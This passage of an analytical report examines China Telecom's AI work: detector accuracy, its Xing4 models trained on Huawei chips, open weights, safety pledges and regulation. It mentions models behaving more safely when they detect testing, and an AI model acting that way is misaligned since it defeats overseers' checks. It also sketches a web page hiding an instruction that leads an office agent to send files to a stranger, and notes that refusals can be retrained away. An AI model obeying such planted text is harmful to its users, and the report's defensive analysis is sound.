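China Telecom also uses AI to detect dangers directly. Its fire-warning service monitors 400,000 cameras for smoke and flames and caught more than 300 fires in 2026, according to the October account on China.com. If each camera had given one false alarm over the same period, there would have been about 1,300 false alarms for every real fire. The company gives no false-alarm figure, but it says staff can phone the customer in addition to the automatic calls and texts, which gives a person the chance to check.

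Liu Guiqing, China Telecom's general manager, told a UN-backed summit in July 2025 that the company's technology identified scam calls with over 80 per cent accuracy and deepfake videos with over 90 per cent, according to a transcript in Digital Watch's *Embracing AI for Good* (2025). He didn't say how often it mistakes legitimate calls for scams or real videos for deepfakes.

If 10 calls in every 1,000 are scams, and the detector is right about 80 per cent of both scams and honest calls, it catches 8 of the 10 scams but also flags 198 of the 990 honest calls. Only 8 of its 206 warnings, or about 4 per cent, are right. The number of scams and the equal accuracy on scams and honest calls are both assumptions. The result depends heavily on the second, as the table shows for a detector that always catches 8 scams.

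| Honest calls wrongly flagged | False alarms per 1,000 calls | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 198 | 4% |
| 5% | about 50 | 14% |
| 1% | about 10 | 45% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | 89% |

Liu may also have used "accuracy" to mean that 80 per cent of the flagged calls were scams. The warnings would then be quite reliable, but the figure wouldn't show how many scams the system missed. If he meant that the system labels 80 per cent of all calls correctly, that would be poor, because with 10 scams in 1,000 calls, a detector that never gave a warning would score 99 per cent.

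As DoNews describes it, the company's call assistant warns customers and leaves the decision to them. This is the company's best defense, because a false alarm does much less harm than blocking a call from a hospital. But people who get 24 false warnings for every real one will probably start to ignore them all.

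## What has China Telecom built and promised on AI safety?

China Telecom builds its AI agents on its own Xingchen models. The Xingchen language models were called TeleChat until 2026, when the company introduced the Xing4 series. Li is more closely connected to these models than to most of the group's safety work. He co-wrote the *TeleChat Technical Report* (2024) and is the corresponding author of the report on the third generation, *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

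### From TeleChat to Xing4.1

| Series | Date | Parameters | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat | January 2024 | 3, 7 and 12 billion | 7- and 12-billion chat models, code, some training data |
| TeleChat2.5 | April 2025 | 35 and 115 billion | Chat model weights |
| TeleChat3-MoE | December 2025 | 105, 438 and 1,119 billion | Some or all of the models |
| Xing4.0 | September 2026 | 29 billion | Weights |
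| Xing4.1-Preview | November 2026 | 285 billion | Weights in two formats |

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and its weights are the file that holds them. The recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, so only a small share of the parameters is used at a time. The largest TeleChat3 model has 384 such experts and picks eight for each token, plus one that it always uses. Xing4.1 activates 17 billion of its 285 billion parameters, which reduces the computation needed to run it.

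The company has claimed since 2024 that it can train large models without foreign chips. That year TeleAI announced two models trained entirely on Chinese chips, one with a trillion parameters. Ben Jiang of the South China Morning Post noted in *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters trained with Chinese chips* that the company hadn't named the chips, although it had a partnership with Huawei. The next reports give more detail. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) thanks two Huawei teams for engineering support on a cluster of Ascend chips. Liu and colleagues trained TeleChat3 from start to finish on Ascend chips with Huawei's MindSpore software, using 8,192 chips for the trillion-parameter model. Seventeen of the paper's 54 authors work for Huawei.

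The team used 8,192 of the newer Ascend 910C chips for Xing4.1, according to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). The chip multiplies matrices quickly but is weaker at other calculations and at moving data in and out of memory. The engineers therefore chose 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which raised training speed by about 10 per cent, 量子位 reported in *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). They are now training a trillion-parameter successor on the same platform.

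The weights were already available when China Telecom formally launched Xing4.1 on 4 December, according to IT之家's *中国电信发布星辰大模型 Xing4.1-Preview，基于国产芯片、框架完成训练* (2026). In an announcement carried by 第一财经 as *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), Huawei credited the model to a laboratory in China Telecom's AI subsidiary, not to TeleAI. Li may have contributed to it as the group's chief scientist, but the credit is not evidence that Xing4.1 was his project in the way TeleChat3 was.

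### What do domestic chips do for safety?

Li's known argument for domestic chips, in a report he co-signed, is about engineering. In it, Liu and colleagues present their methods as a foundation for building large models on such hardware. They also say that releasing the models and training tools will help further research, much as the first TeleChat team said of its own release. Neither report presents these choices as safety measures, so crediting Li with a safety argument for them would be a stretch.

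The chairman, Ke Ruiwen, has made "national chips train national models" (国芯训国模) a company slogan. The practical reason is the limited supply of foreign chips. Yun Peng (2026) wrote in *国芯训国模，真交卷了* that access to foreign high-end computing had tightened again the day before the Xing4.1 report came out, turning Chinese chips from a backup plan into a necessity.

Secure supply does help with one kind of safety. If a hospital or a rescue service relies on a model, its developer needs computing power to repair and retrain it, and a foreign government shouldn't be able to cut that off. But the protection may be incomplete. RCR Wireless describes the chips used for TeleChat3 as domestically designed, which leaves open whether some components came from abroad. China Telecom also now depends heavily on a single supplier, Huawei, for both chips and software.

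None of this makes a model more truthful or harder to misuse. It also weakens one of the few ways that other countries can slow Chinese AI development if they think it is becoming dangerous. But the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose contributors include two people from China Telecom, argues that export restrictions haven't stopped AI from spreading and have left less room for countries to cooperate on its risks. A restriction may slow a rival a little and still make it less willing to talk.

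New hardware also brings a technical problem. In one project Liu and colleagues describe, the same model learned differently on two hardware platforms. The engineers eventually traced the fault to how one software framework applied weight decay, a routine that keeps parameters from growing too large. The trillion-parameter successor to Xing4.1 had a lower training error than the smaller model but did worse in evaluations, because of small numerical differences between training the model and running it.

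The results of a safety test on one set of chips and software may not hold exactly on another. Xing4.1 is available in a MindSpore version and a converted PyTorch version, so testers should check the version people will use.

### What can outsiders do with the weights?

Anyone who downloads a model can test it without China Telecom's permission. They can try to provoke harmful answers, examine its internal workings, and publish findings the company dislikes. They can also run it on their own machines, without sending their documents to an outside server.

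But an inspector needs more than the weights. The European Open Source AI Index's *TeleChat* entry lists TeleChat2.5's training data as undocumented and its licence as unknown. The company also didn't release the base model, the version before fine-tuning, so outsiders can't compare the two to see how much fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour. It shared more in 2024, when it published part of the first TeleChat's training data. For Xing4.1 it has published a 32-page account of how it trained the model, which is useful to other engineers, but an auditor can't learn from it what was in the data.

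The main drawback of open weights is that the company can't take them back. If someone finds a serious flaw in a model that runs only on China Telecom's servers, the company can fix it or switch the model off. With Xing4.1, it can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, or leave out the filters China Telecom uses in its own service. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state research institute, acknowledged in its January 2026 report that simple safeguards of this kind don't work well for open models, because harm can arise anywhere in a long chain of developers and users.

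Withholding Xing4.1 would achieve little if criminals can download an equally good model elsewhere. Xing4.1 tied for third place in a November 2026 ranking of AI agents by SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing group, with 96.2 points against 96.6 for the leaders. The argument gets weaker as China Telecom's models improve, because a model that led the field would give people abilities they couldn't get from another download. Whether to release the weights of the planned trillion-parameter model is therefore the harder decision, and China Telecom should test the model for dangerous abilities before deciding.

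### What the subsidiary signed

In December 2024, China Telecom's AI subsidiary joined Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and 13 other companies in signing the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Neither TeleAI nor the parent group signed, although China Mobile did so as a group. The commitments therefore cover the company credited with Xing4.1 but not, at least formally, TeleAI, the institute behind TeleChat3.

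Signatories promise to have expert teams attack their models before each release or update (red-teaming). They also promise to explain each model's abilities, suitable uses and limits, and to tell the public about its risks. On frontier risks, they promise to study bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. They commit to "appropriate safety measures" for open models but do not define "appropriate".

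The commitments are reasonable practices, but it would be hard to show that a company had broken them. Signatories must set "realistic" risk baselines, but they choose those baselines themselves. The commitments don't specify a level of danger at which a company must stop, an outside body that must see the red-team results, or a penalty.

Red-teaming can also miss unsafe behavior if a model can tell it is being tested and acts differently. CAICT, which drafted the commitments, describes this limit in its own report, citing research in which reasoning models with 32 to 671 billion parameters behaved more safely during tests. Xing4.1 is within that size range. That doesn't show it would do the same, but a good test should allow for the possibility.

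A revised version followed in July 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), its signatories also promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent its misuse in high-risk situations. The paper counts five new companies that signed the revision. CAICT instead reports 22 signatories to the original text, the first 17 plus the same five. The two accounts may describe the same signatures in different ways, so this report says only that China Telecom's subsidiary signed the 2024 version.

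So far, checking has relied on companies' descriptions of their own work. In July 2025, 18 companies published a total of 43 examples, on topics such as their safety teams, red-team methods and emergency procedures. CAICT's report doesn't name the 18. If most signatories took part, China Telecom's subsidiary was probably among them, but that is a guess. Outside testing could show whether the disclosures are true, but the report treats it as something for the industry to develop in future.

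In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) saw the Chinese commitments as moving closer to Western ones. They differ most in what happens when a model becomes dangerous. Several Western developers have frontier safety policies, in which they say in advance which abilities they will test for, what result would count as dangerous and what they will then do. For example, a company might promise to keep a model's weights private if the model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon.

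The alliance's commitments don't go that far, so signing them doesn't replace such a policy. One Chinese template is the framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published in July 2025. It has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can halt development or release. China Telecom could adopt something similar for its trillion-parameter model without waiting for a new law.

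### Guarding the agents

In September 2025 China Telecom published a white paper on agent security with partners including Huawei, Ant Group, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 2025), an announcement by one of the partners, describes four stages at which things can go wrong: when an agent takes in information, plans, learns or remembers, and acts. The white paper recommends 33 measures and divides responsibility for them among the organisations involved.

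The stages are useful because one attack can pass through all of them. For example, an office agent might read a web page with a hidden instruction to send files to a stranger. The agent may mistake the instruction for part of its task, add it to its plan, store it for later and send the files. A filter on web pages could stop this early, and requiring a person to approve every outgoing file could stop it at the end. Having both is sensible, since either may fail.

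China Telecom appears to have used much the same scheme in TeleAgent, its office assistant, whose protections cover perception, reasoning, execution and memory. According to DoNews, TeleAgent was one of the first Chinese agents to pass CAICT's security test for enterprise agents of its type. This is the best evidence of outside testing for any of the company's AI products. But the account gives no score, number of attacks or failure rate, so readers can't tell how hard the test was to pass or how well TeleAgent did.

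The answer matters more as TeleAgent grows. It had about 300,000 registered users in July 2026 and more than 3 million by December, according to Ke's speeches. Ke also said that its wide use sends the company a great deal of data, which helps train the models (Xin Wenhui). The 2024 commitments allow access to users' private data and uploaded documents only for authorised purposes. Ke didn't explain what users agree to, or whether customers who run TeleAgent on their own machines are exempt. The company should answer both questions publicly.

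China Telecom sells a platform called Yunxi (云悉) that protects other organisations' AI and has more than 9,300 government and business customers. Related products include a gateway that records which models employees use, controls on what agents may do, and a filter that checks a model's inputs and outputs. These products mainly defend against attackers and careless staff, but some would help even if the model itself were at fault. For example, an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, whether a hacker has tricked it or it has misunderstood its task.

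The customer figure shows that Yunxi is selling but doesn't show whether it works. A buyer would want to know what share of attacks the filter catches and how often it blocks legitimate work. The controls also monitor what employees do online, so an employer could use a product bought for AI safety to watch its staff.

The tests the company publicises most measure its models' abilities. Its release announcement for Xing4.1, *星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview正式发布 以技术创新推动国产AI普惠应用* (DoNews), gives scores for coding and agent tasks. The TeleChat3 report has chapters on architecture, numerical accuracy and training speed, but none on harmful answers or dangerous abilities. RCR Wireless mentions a "thinking" mode that makes TeleChat3's reasoning traceable. That could help an auditor, provided the written reasoning is what led to the answer.

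### A better standard, from a report it contributed to

Staff from China Telecom and its cybersecurity company also contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Li isn't listed as a contributor to this report or the 2025 one. Contributors supplied material or comments, and the 2026 report states that it doesn't represent any institution's position, so its recommendations aren't promises by China Telecom.

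The report's recommendations would make good commitments, though. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the option to roll a system back or shut it down. A company can't roll back or shut down copies of a model that others have already downloaded, so one that took the advice seriously would have to do its most careful testing before an open release. The report also calls for a way to check safety commitments and compare them over time, which is what the Chinese commitments most lack.

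### Does the law make up for weak promises?

A strong reply to complaints about unenforced pledges is that Chinese companies need pledges less because the law already binds them. Since August 2023, providers of public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. According to Zhang and colleagues, they must show, among other things, respect for "core socialist values", protection against discrimination and adequate reliability. A national standard from 2025 sets out tests for 31 categories of risk. It is formally a recommendation, but providers can use it to see what an assessment is likely to involve.

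A regulator has a say before China Telecom offers a chatbot to the public. The company's state owner can also give it instructions that a private developer might fight in court. In these respects, China Telecom is under tighter control than the wording of the 2024 commitments suggests.

The rules are strongest in the areas where the pledges matter least. Zhang and colleagues find that the rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security, not catastrophic risks such as help with weapons or loss of human control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework names those dangers and the misuse of open models, but it is non-binding guidance. A model could pass an assessment of its political and discriminatory content without anyone checking whether it could help an amateur break into a power company's network.

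The rules also focus on public services, and many of China Telecom's customers are organisations that run AI internally. Someone who downloads Xing4.1 and uses it privately may never deal with a regulator. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain safety policies. Until regulators do so, China Telecom can largely decide for itself how carefully to check its next open model for such risks.
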